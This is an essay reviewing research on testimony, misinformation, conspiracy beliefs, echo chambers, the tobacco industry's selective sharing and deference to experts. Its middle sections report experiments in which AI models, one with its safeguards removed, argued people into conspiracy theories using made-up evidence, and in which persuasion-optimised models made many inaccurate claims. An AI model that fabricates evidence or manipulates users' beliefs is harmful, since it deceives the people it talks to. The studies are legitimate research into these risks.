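These results support Mercier about news headlines, with two reservations. Asking people how accurate a headline is prompts them to think about accuracy, which they may not do when scrolling in daily life. The false headlines were also ones that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, so the experiments can't show how people would respond to a falsehood too specialized for anyone to have checked.

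*Book Review*, a review of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, agrees that scholars have exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that people's vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Deception can succeed even when most people are vigilant, since a swindler who fools one person in a thousand can make a living. Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without a wallet.

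Mercier also thinks that many odd beliefs have little effect on what people do. Someone who had seen their boss shredding incriminating documents would probably be frightened and keep quiet, but people who believe in a vast government plot often announce it to everyone. Mercier calls beliefs like the one about the plot *reflective*. People may hold them with full confidence, but they don't act on them as they would on something they had seen. Many laypeople's beliefs about electrons are probably reflective too, so whether a belief is reflective does not show whether it is true.

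### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists used to think that evidence could do little to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, because such people distrust official sources or hold their beliefs for social reasons. Most attempts to change their minds have had small effects. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis covering 27,996 people, found that interventions reduced these beliefs by an average of only 0.16 standard deviations.

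In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported a much larger effect. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had an AI model argue against those reasons in a short written conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why this worked by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of two experiments, participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI.

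| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so some of the other features may have small effects. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though less than those who trusted it.

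So believers do respond to evidence when it addresses their own reasons, but most didn't give up their theories. After the standard conversation in the second experiment, average belief was still 66 out of 100, and only 23 per cent of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it.

The AI could also reduce belief when it had little evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations after two crises, one of them the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Hardly anyone had yet investigated the new theories, but their supporters had little evidence either, so an appeal to think critically and admit uncertainty may have been enough.

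*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI lowered participants' belief in false claims but did not make them lastingly better at telling true claims from false ones on their own. That is what one would expect if they had accepted the AI's evidence as testimony.

### Arguing people into them

If people accept evidence they can't check, a dishonest speaker should be able to persuade them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. When the theories were checked, 91 per cent were rated false.

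In the first experiment, the researchers removed the safeguards from the model GPT-4o. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. Participants who had heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. In one of its conversations, a participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent, partly because of evidence the AI had made up. That confidence was 10 per cent after a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims.

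These results come close to Alexander's case of an argument that convinces equally often whether or not it is true. One difference seemed to favour the truth, since 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. But average belief started at 55, which gave a typical participant more room to move down than up and may explain part of the gap.

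Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants who heard the case for a theory and then a correction believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they got the correction immediately and from the same kind of source, and outside the laboratory people may never get one.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced the rise in belief from about 12 points to 4.6 and left the effect of arguing against theories almost unchanged. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI didn't do so, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out the context. Someone who argues that a government is hiding contact with aliens can truthfully mention documents that it kept secret for decades, and a listener who checked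 every sentence would find no lie.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. They wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post them. After hearing the case against a theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it from Claude, Grok or Gemini, the share rose by less than 9 points, and these rises could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, which rarely made the case it was supposed to make, the share fell by 21 points. People may want better evidence to risk their reputation than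 to change their minds privately.

### Persuading with many facts

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on British political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to use stories or moral appeals also worked less well than telling them to concentrate on facts. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

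The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Another model was no more persuasive when they told it to make things up, and across the whole study the number of false claims had no detectable effect on persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The models may have made more mistakes because they were trying to produce more facts.

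A listener can't easily protect themselves by checking a few claims. In the conditions that persuaded people most, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and about 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. Someone who looked up three at random would find them all accurate about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and might then believe the other 19.

Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. The participants in all these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a machine in ordinary life. Still, the results show why the number of facts in an argument is a poor reason to believe it when the listener can't check them and the speaker has chosen which to mention.

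### Warning people about manipulation

Another defence is to teach people how manipulators work before they meet one. Psychologists call this *inoculation* or *prebunking*, by analogy with a vaccine. The Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, who has done much to promote it, writes that people can catch misinformation "much like a disease". A review of his book *Foolproof* in Boston Review argues that the book's central ideas do not stand up to scrutiny.

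The warnings do teach people to recognize the techniques. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) developed six short videos about manipulation tactics and logical fallacies. Their first study tested three of the videos, on polarizing language, conspiracy theories and fake experts, with 1,583 people. Each video made viewers better at detecting manipulation than a control group.

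But spotting a technique does not show that a claim is false, since a true warning about smoking may also appeal to fear and quote a doctor. Guo, Ye and colleagues analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and found that about 65 per cent appealed to authority. That figure alone gives no reason to distrust a claim that quotes an authority, because the likelihood ratio also depends on how often true claims quote one.

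Training can also make people suspicious of everything. Psychologists separate this from real improvement by using *signal detection theory*, which calculates two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here H is the share of true items that a person accepts, F is the share of false items they accept, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The number d′ measures how well the person distinguishes true from false, and c measures how reluctant they are to accept anything. The table shows two invented results of a training course.

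| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After, if people become more suspicious | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After, if people become better judges | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

A researcher who tested people only on false items would prefer the second row to the third, although the people in the second row have mostly just become harder to convince.

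Critics say that inoculation makes people more sceptical without making them better judges. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* reports that Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found this when they applied signal detection theory to earlier experiments. A second group collected new data and came to the same conclusion.

The latest meta-analyses conflict. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and did not make them more suspicious in general. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that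 inoculation and media literacy training did not improve this ability and made people more inclined to call items false. Paying people for correct answers improved it without making them more suspicious.

Stafford points out that proponents of inoculation ran the 33 experiments in the favourable analysis. They may run better trials because they know the method well, or they may choose test items that suit it. If the false items in a trial are full of the techniques the video just taught and the true items are not, people can score well just by spotting the techniques. A fairer test would use true and false items that are equally emotional and quote equally impressive experts.

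*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of training designed to avoid making people suspicious of claims in general. Some of the 749 American participants were taught about 13 groups of persuasion strategies and reminded that using such a strategy does not make a claim false. Each participant then rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. The gap between the ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider among trained participants than among untrained ones, but this could be chance. It was 0.42 points wider for claims about unfamiliar topics and hardly any wider for familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall with training.

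The result for unfamiliar topics is encouraging, because laypeople can't judge claims about them in other ways. But it came from a secondary test, and the lower end of the estimate was close to zero (0.03 points). Inoculation therefore probably helps a little at best, and whether it makes people more suspicious seems to depend on how trainers deliver it.

### How much there is to gain

Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Mercier have argued that even a perfect defence against misinformation would prevent few errors, because most people see little of it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 news items someone sees are reliable and 5 are false, and that they believe 30 per cent of the false ones, or 1.5 items. Making them immune to falsehood would prevent those 1.5 errors. Persuading them to accept another 1.6 per cent or so of the 95 reliable items would do as much good.

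General suspicion looks much worse on these figures. The people in the table who became more suspicious accepted 10 percentage points fewer items of each kind. Someone who sees 95 reliable items and 5 false ones would therefore avoid half a false belief, on average, and lose 9.5 true ones. Experiments can hide this loss because they show people far more falsehoods than they would normally see. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, 13 of the 20 claims were false.

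The argument counts every error equally, but some errors do much more harm than others. Missing a true story about a by-election does most readers no harm, while believing that bleach cures an infection can kill. If accepting a falsehood were on average ten times as harmful as missing a truth, preventing those 1.5 errors would do as much good as raising acceptance of reliable items by about 16 percentage points. Making people more suspicious would still do more harm than good, because avoiding half a false belief would make up for losing only 5 of the 9.5 true ones.

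The 5 per cent is also an average, and some people see far more false items. A member of a group that teaches people to distrust outside sources might see 40 false items in every 100. If they believed 30 per cent of those, they would hold 12 false beliefs. To make up for them, they would have to believe 12 more of the 60 reliable items, an increase of 20 percentage points.

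## When the trusted source is wrong

A group that teaches its members to distrust outsiders keeps out the truth by misusing the sound habit of considering who is speaking before believing what they say. Other failures of trust also begin with habits that usually work, such as letting a well-informed person sum up a debate or believing a series of genuine studies.

### Echo chambers and bubbles

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. People in an *epistemic bubble* don't hear the other side because nobody around them mentions it, whereas people in an *echo chamber* may hear it every day but have learned to distrust anyone who says it.

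Bubbles often form by accident, because people choose friends they like and then get their news from them. Nguyen imagines having only professors of aesthetics as friends. They might be intelligent and reliable and pass on everything about the New York art world, yet never mention that the country was sliding into fascism. One conversation with somebody else could correct this, since a person in a bubble has no particular reason to disbelieve outsiders.

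Nguyen's account of echo chambers draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the audience of Rush Limbaugh, an American conservative radio host. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and explained opposing views in ways that made the people who held them seem dishonest. Jamieson and Cappella found evidence that listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with contrary views.

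Some researchers have found that American liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, and conclude that worries about echo chambers are exaggerated. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, in which people don't encounter opposing views. A member of an echo chamber can read the other side's newspapers just to learn what opponents want people to believe.

Members of an echo chamber can also treat criticism as support for their beliefs. In 2016, members of an online forum believed that leading Democrats ran a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizza restaurant. One member, Edgar Welch, went there with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other members decided that Welch was a paid actor and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy.

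Nguyen says that when a leader correctly predicts what outsiders will say, followers gain some reason to trust the leader more. Whether they do depends on how likely outsiders were to say it if the leader was wrong. If outsiders would call the group deluded whether or not its story was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing them say it should not change the followers' confidence. Welch's report was evidence against the forum's story, because he was certain to find no captives if the restaurant was innocent, whereas a conspiracy powerful enough to stage such a scene might not have done so.

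People in echo chambers may also be more open to outside arguments than Nguyen suggests, since many believers in conspiracy theories became less confident when an AI argued against the reasons they gave for their beliefs. But those experiments did not recruit from closed groups, whose members might have learned to distrust the AI too.

### Predicting what critics will say

The philosopher Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) describes a technique that echo chambers often use but also works outside them. The speaker says, in effect, "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". In one of Begby's examples, the television host Bill O'Reilly said in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly added that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were new technology and the high cost of doing business.

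Begby argues that such a warning can make it rational to discount what Obama says later. Someone who trusts a speaker's claim normally also trusts that the speaker has weighed the evidence on both sides. If the speaker mentions the opposing view and still rejects it, the listener can infer that the speaker has already taken it into account. Begby also argues from probability that evidence a listener fully expected should change their mind less than evidence that surprises them.

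Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that predicting disagreement does not in itself give a listener reason to dismiss it. Suppose a stranger says that it is two o'clock but that other people will say four. A listener should trust this stranger less than one who simply gives the time, because the warning reveals a disagreement. Begby thinks the technique works best on subjects where people already suspect their opponents' motives, so Butzer also imagines a passer-by who criticizes a Supreme Court ruling on abortion and warns that others will defend it. This gives the listener no reason to ignore the next passer-by. If a professor of constitutional law said the same thing, the listener could reasonably trust the professor over most people who later disagreed, but only because the listener already had grounds for that trust. The warning would not give the listener a reason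 to side with the first professor if an equally eminent one disagreed.

Butzer seems right. Begby's point about surprise is correct, but a warning only tells the listener about the disagreement earlier and doesn't cancel it. Suppose a listener is 80 per cent sure of something and would drop to 50 per cent on meeting a well-informed critic. If a reliable speaker tells them that such critics exist, they should drop to about 50 per cent straight away. The technique misleads people who never make that adjustment, either when they hear the warning or when they meet the critic. It can also mislead someone who has good reason to trust the speaker above everyone else, such as a young child listening to a parent.

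### Fields where beginners cannot recognize skill

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen describes fields in which only skilled people can tell who else is skilled. A field is a *cognitive island* if outsiders can't test its experts either directly or through a linked field that they can test. Axe-throwing is not an island, because anyone can see whether a supposed expert hits the target. Particle physics is not one either. Outsiders can't judge a physicist's work, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor produces electricity. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands.

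In some subjects, beginners have to choose teachers using the same judgment that the teachers are supposed to improve. A student of poetry who mistakes obscurity for depth will admire the most obscure critic, learn to value obscurity even more, and choose the next critic accordingly. This can happen even if nobody lies and the student works hard.

According to Nguyen, advice can still help on an island. A person with fairly good judgment can find someone with better judgment, and experts can catch each other's mistakes. But advice is unlikely to help a person who starts out badly wrong. For example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a moral adviser will probably pick a bad one.

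Few claims in physics belong to islands, because so much of physics is used in devices. But even when a field is not a perfect island, outsiders may be unable to check it for years. Nguyen calls such a field a "cognitive swamp" and gives the example of high finance before the mortgage crash. The public eventually got a clear but very expensive test of the bankers' expertise.

### The tobacco strategy

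Listeners can also form false beliefs when every report they hear is genuine. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article about cigarettes and cancer. The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. The heads of the large American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed to counter the findings with scientific research.

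In 1954 tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, officially to support research on smoking and health, and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later used documents released through lawsuits to show that the companies' own researchers had already linked smoking to health risks. One of the committee's pamphlets, which promoted favourable findings and questioned the others, went to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

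Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, divide the strategy into two parts. In *selective sharing*, the industry promoted independent research that suited it. In *biased production*, it paid for studies and published only the ones it liked. Historians can't rerun the 1950s without the campaign, so Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to see whether the strategy could work by itself.

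### How genuine results can mislead

The scientists in the model compare two treatments. They all know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it on, say, ten patients, while those who favour A learn nothing about B from their own work. The scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network.

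Everyone in the model updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If B works x times in n trials, then

new odds that B is better = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(2x − n)

where p is B's success rate if it is the better treatment, here 0.55. Seven successes in ten trials multiply the odds by about 2.2, and four successes multiply them by about 0.67.

The model also has policy makers, who run no experiments and start out sceptical of B. They listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' results and passes on only those that make B look worse than A. The propagandist doesn't invent, fund or alter anything.

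In many versions of the model, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. This can happen because B fails more often than it works in about 26 per cent of honest ten-patient studies, purely by chance. If 20 scientists are testing B, the propagandist has about five such studies to pass on in each round. The table shows this example for a policy maker who starts out 25 per cent confident in B, assuming average results in every round.

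| What the policy maker hears each round | Effect on the odds per round | Confidence in B after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scientists | × 7.4 | over 99.9% |
| Ten scientists and the propagandist | × 0.31 | 0.1% |
| All 20 scientists and the propagandist | × 2.3 | 96% |
| A journalist who reports two results at random | × 1.5 | 71% |
| A journalist who reports one result for B and one against | × 1.1 | 36% |

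The policy makers in the second and third rows count some studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran the model without double counting and got similar results, though the propagandist had less influence. In the example, a policy maker would then need to hear directly from nine of the 20 scientists, instead of 16, to move towards the truth on average.

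The last row represents a journalist who tries to be fair. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used this rule to demand airtime. In the model, balanced reporting never led policy makers to more accurate beliefs than random reporting, and it often slowed them down considerably.

Larger studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to share. If each scientist treated 100 patients instead of ten, about 13 per cent of the studies would give the wrong result, and with 1,000 patients only about one in 1,500 would. A company that runs its own trials therefore has an incentive to keep them small. If it tests B on 1,000 patients and treats each patient as a separate study, it can publish about 450 failures and hide the successes, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour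 B.

Selective sharing is often more effective, cheaper and harder to detect than biased production. A company can also fund honest scientists whose methods happen to suit it. For example, industry funded researchers who tested heart drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, and the drugs looked very successful. Studies that counted deaths, which industry had not funded, later showed that the drugs were killing patients.

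Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy makers as updating rationally, and the policy makers do apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result, but they treat the propagandist's studies as a random sample. A policy maker who knew that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist had passed on every unfavourable one could draw the opposite conclusion. If B were worse than A, about ten of the 20 should have been unfavourable. Receiving only five is about 15 times as likely if B is better. Real readers seldom know how many studies they haven't seen, so they can rarely make this correction.

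The model shows that the strategy could have worked, but not how much it delayed action on smoking. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave money to politicians.

### Beliefs that please other people

Social feedback can also keep a false belief in place. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, who ran the experiment on whom people accept as a climate expert, explains that one person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate but may greatly affect how friends and customers treat that person. His example is a barber in a small South Carolina town, who would risk losing his job if he asked his customers to sign a petition for action on climate change.

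Kahan thinks people also reason in ways that protect their place in a group. In a 2012 survey of Americans, he and his colleagues found that people who knew more science were more divided along cultural lines about climate change. They then tested people's reasoning by showing 1,111 Americans invented results for a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks helpful if you compare only 223 with 107, but 75 per cent of its users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others.

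Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers usually did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skill helped much more when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate participants were the most divided.

Later research supports only part of this. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found in another national survey that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarized about climate change, evolution and the Big Bang. They found little polarization about genetically modified food or nanotechnology. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) tested the claim about numerical skill in a large American sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

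The surveys may also have another explanation. Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, argues that experiments on biased reasoning rarely account for what participants already believed from sources they trusted. Educated people may know better what their own side's experts say. Someone whose trusted sources say that handgun bans reduce crime also has a reason to recheck a table that seems to indicate the opposite. This could justify the extra checking, but not a wrong answer about what the table shows.

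Approval can also change what people say without changing what they believe. Levy describes an experiment in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's first inaugurations. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, yet a substantial minority of Trump voters picked Trump's as the larger, probably to show support for their side.

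### Whether trusting the wrong source is irrational

In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy asks why people reject what scientists have established about climate change, evolution and vaccines. He calls a belief *bad* if it conflicts with the view of the relevant authorities even though that view or the evidence is widely available. Levy had started a book that attributed such beliefs to irrationality, but changed his mind during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

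He compares the believer to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the tourist office's map. The tourist reads the map correctly and has no reason to suspect it. Laypeople who can't judge climate data have to rely on *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people respond to it. They look for signs that a source is competent and means well, and for agreement among the sources they trust. If someone has tampered with those signs, people who respond to them properly will still end up with false beliefs. On this account, a conservative who rejects climate science because trusted politicians and broadcasters call it a hoax is reasoning much like a liberal who accepts it.

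Beliefs such as the one about the pizza restaurant seem too strange for this explanation, but Levy answers that far fewer people hold them than polls suggest. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six existing conspiracy theories and one they had made up, in which the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the made-up theory endorsed 4.08 of the six existing ones on average, compared with 0.50 for everyone else. More than half of those who endorsed the made-up theory said both that 5G networks spread the coronavirus and that the virus did not exist.

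In an American survey, 8 per cent of respondents said they had used bleach or other cleaning products to fight COVID-19. After the researchers removed people who gave absurd answers to other questions, such as saying they had died of a heart attack, only 12 of them remained. Nine had clicked the wrong answer, two had swallowed cleaning products by accident, and one claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds.

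Some of the people who said they believed the raccoon claim may have been careless rather than joking, but either way the poll results overstate how many people believe it. This makes Levy's theory easier to defend, because it no longer has to explain the strangest answers. Those answers can still do harm, since other people may take them as sincere testimony.

### Flattering sources and missed warnings

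One objection is that people choose sources who tell them what they want to hear. Jamieson and Cappella suggest that people join echo chambers partly for the sense of belonging, and Nguyen agrees that someone who abandons good sources for comforting ones is usually to blame. Levy replies that it is reasonable for people to prefer sources who share their values, because those sources are less likely to exploit them.

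In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero points out that doctors, lawyers and politicians often have different interests from the people they advise. For example, a doctor may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was unavoidable, so the patient has good reason to ask whose interests the doctor is serving.

But shared values are evidence of a source's goodwill, not its competence. Voting the same way as a listener doesn't give a broadcaster better access to ice cores. Choosing a source for its goodwill also differs from choosing it for its conclusions. People who chose it for its conclusions may reject it when those conclusions change, as happened to the flat-Earth advocate Campanella when he reported the midnight sun.

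Another objection is that these people had evidence that their sources were unreliable. Anyone who denies climate change can easily find out that climate scientists disagree with them. Levy would say that knowing this doesn't help someone who has reason to distrust the scientists. Nguyen supports him with the case of a teenager raised in an echo chamber. The teenager looks up new sources, checks the people behind them and rejects those who seem unreliable, but judges them using beliefs learned from trusted parents and teachers.

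Still, people can notice some warning signs without trusting the authorities. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, for example, had a name that identified its sponsor. If a leader predicts mass arrests on a certain day and none happen, any follower can see that the prediction failed. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen mentions that laypeople can reasonably lose trust in nutrition science by noticing how often it reverses its recent advice. Levy himself says that people are rational to rely on testimony only while they stay sensitive to signs that it is unreliable. A follower who explains away the tenth failed prediction as easily as the first does not meet that standard.

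Levy's view may also excuse too much. He writes that bad beliefs are, in central cases, the product of "genuinely and wholly rational processes". Yet in 2026 he accepts that researchers have no decisive way to distinguish biased reasoning from rational reasoning that starts from different beliefs. This weakens any confident claim that climate sceptics are irrational, but it equally weakens his own claim that the processes behind bad beliefs are wholly rational.

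The philosopher Quassim Cassam takes the opposite view and attributes many such beliefs to bad intellectual character. His invented example is Oliver, a gullible, closed-minded man who thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Oliver and Nguyen's teenager could hold the same belief and cite the same websites. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know what other sources each of them had and how they responded when their sources were wrong. Levy's account fits the teenager much better than it fits Oliver, and nobody has counted how many believers resemble each. His account also doesn't excuse the people who spread the false information, such as the tobacco executives.

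### Repairing the sources of trust

If false beliefs come mainly from misleading signs, teaching people logic will do little to correct them. Levy would rather make the signs more accurate, for example by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts. He calls this *epistemic engineering* and acknowledges that it may seem manipulative. The worry is weaker when the authorities remove a false sign, such as a fake medical degree, than when they add signs of their own to steer people towards a conclusion.

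Levy also wants the authorities to deserve more trust. In the United States, distrust of official health advice is highest among groups that have the worst health and have suffered medical neglect and unethical experiments. Better treatment might remove their reasons for distrust in a way that better leaflets would not. Levy also recommends messengers who share the audience's values, such as evangelical pastors who accept evolution. He thinks schools should teach that scientists compete for money and jobs and depend on each other's word, because pupils who expect disinterested geniuses may stop trusting science altogether when they learn how it works.

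Nguyen thinks that a person inside an echo chamber would need to suspend their beliefs about whom to trust and start again, giving every source an equal hearing. Few people would have a reason to try this, and those who did would have to give swindlers an equal hearing too. Someone outside the echo chamber can sometimes provide a reason. Derek Black grew up as the child of a neo-Nazi and became a teenage star of white nationalist radio. At college, where most students shunned Black, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, spent years rebuilding a view of the world, and now speaks out against neo-Nazis. One case can't show how often this works, and few doctors have time to build this kind of trust with a patient who distrusts vaccines.

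## What it means to be rational when one cannot test

Levy thinks most people with bad beliefs have reasoned well from misleading signs, while Cassam thinks many of them are gullible. Part of their disagreement is about what rationality requires of someone who can't check a claim. Different philosophers have told such a person to think for themselves, defer to experts, suspend judgment, or weigh the experts' opinion together with the arguments.

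One example shows where this advice differs. Someone watches a video in which a fluent speaker argues that gravity doesn't exist. The speaker says things fall because they are denser than air, as a stone sinks in water, and a helium balloon rises because it is less dense. The speaker adds that nobody has ever seen two objects pull on each other, so physicists must have invented the force to rescue their equations. The viewer remembers some school physics but can't find the mistake and can't repeat Cavendish's experiment.

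### Thinking for oneself

Immanuel Kant's rules for avoiding error included "think for oneself". Hardwig considers this a very common model of rationality and also sees it behind René Descartes's method of systematic doubt. The best argument for it is that people who suspend their own judgment can't tell whether a source is informing or misinforming them.

The viewer might well find the flaw in the video by thinking about it. A difference in density doesn't explain why the stone moves down and not sideways. Water pushes a light object up because the pressure is greater further down, and it is greater there because the water above has weight. The speaker's explanation therefore depends on gravity, the force it was supposed to replace.

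Most viewers won't think of this, though, and the speaker may have ten more arguments. Hardwig objects that people can escape their dependence on some experts but not on all. Someone who tried to escape it entirely would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, estimates that reading all of Wikipedia in one language would take 143 years of full-time work, and that would cover only the non-technical summaries.

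Kant's rule is easier to defend if it doesn't mean believing whatever one finds convincing. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) separates questions about a subject, such as whether humans are warming the climate, from questions about whom to trust on it. A viewer who remembers being fooled by clever arguments, and so decides to trust physicists, has thought for themselves about whom to trust. Nobody can leave all of this thinking to others, because choosing an adviser takes judgment. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) prefers to praise "intellectual interdependence", because praise for autonomy seems to support calls to do your own research.

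### Letting an expert's belief replace one's own reasons

Hardwig concludes that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. If the experts say it isn't, the rational layperson accepts this, even if the objection still seems good to them.

Hardwig makes an exception when the layperson has reason to think an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments.

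Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On this view, an authority's belief *pre-empts* the layperson's own reasons, which means that it replaces them instead of being weighed against them. The layperson still has those reasons but doesn't use them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows they are late, but doesn't treat this as a reason to drive on.

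Raz defends pre-emption by comparing track records. Suppose an authority answers 80 of every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 44 questions, and the authority is right on 32 of those. A layperson who always follows the authority gets 80 right, while one who overrules the authority in a random quarter of the disagreements gets 75.

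Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people do worse than rats at predicting a light's colour. If the light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to predict green on only 75 per cent of trials, so they are right about 62.5 per cent of the time if they can't tell which flashes will be red.

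Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, give another reason for pre-emption. An authority has typically already evaluated the layperson's evidence, and done it better, so a layperson who adds their own reading of that evidence to the authority's judgment counts the evidence twice.

This reason fails when the layperson knows something the authority doesn't. Hicks gives the example of ACT-UP, a group of AIDS activists who mostly had no scientific training but became experts and successfully challenged the health authorities. A defender of pre-emption could say that the officials weren't true authorities on what the activists knew. But Hicks points out that the theory then gives no guidance in such cases.

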